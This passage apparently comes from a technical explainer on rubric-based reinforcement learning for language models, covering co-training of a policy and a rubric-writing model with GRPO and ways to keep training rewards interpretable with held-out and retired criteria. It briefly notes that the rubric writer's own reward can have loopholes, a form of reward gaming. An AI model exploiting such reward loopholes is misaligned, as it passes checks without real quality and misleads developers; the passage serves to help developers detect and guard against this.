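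*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) goes further by using GRPO to train both the policy and the model that writes the rubrics. The rubric writer then has its own reward, which can also have loopholes.

A changing rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret. The reward may fall because new criteria are harder, or rise because revised ones are easier, even when response quality hasn't changed. With random dropping, a developer can avoid this by recording the score on the full rubric, which the judge has marked anyway. With revised rubrics, the developer needs a fixed set of held-out criteria that the rubric writer never sees. Periodically marking a sample of responses on retired criteria also helps, because the developer can then restore any criterion whose pass rate has dropped.
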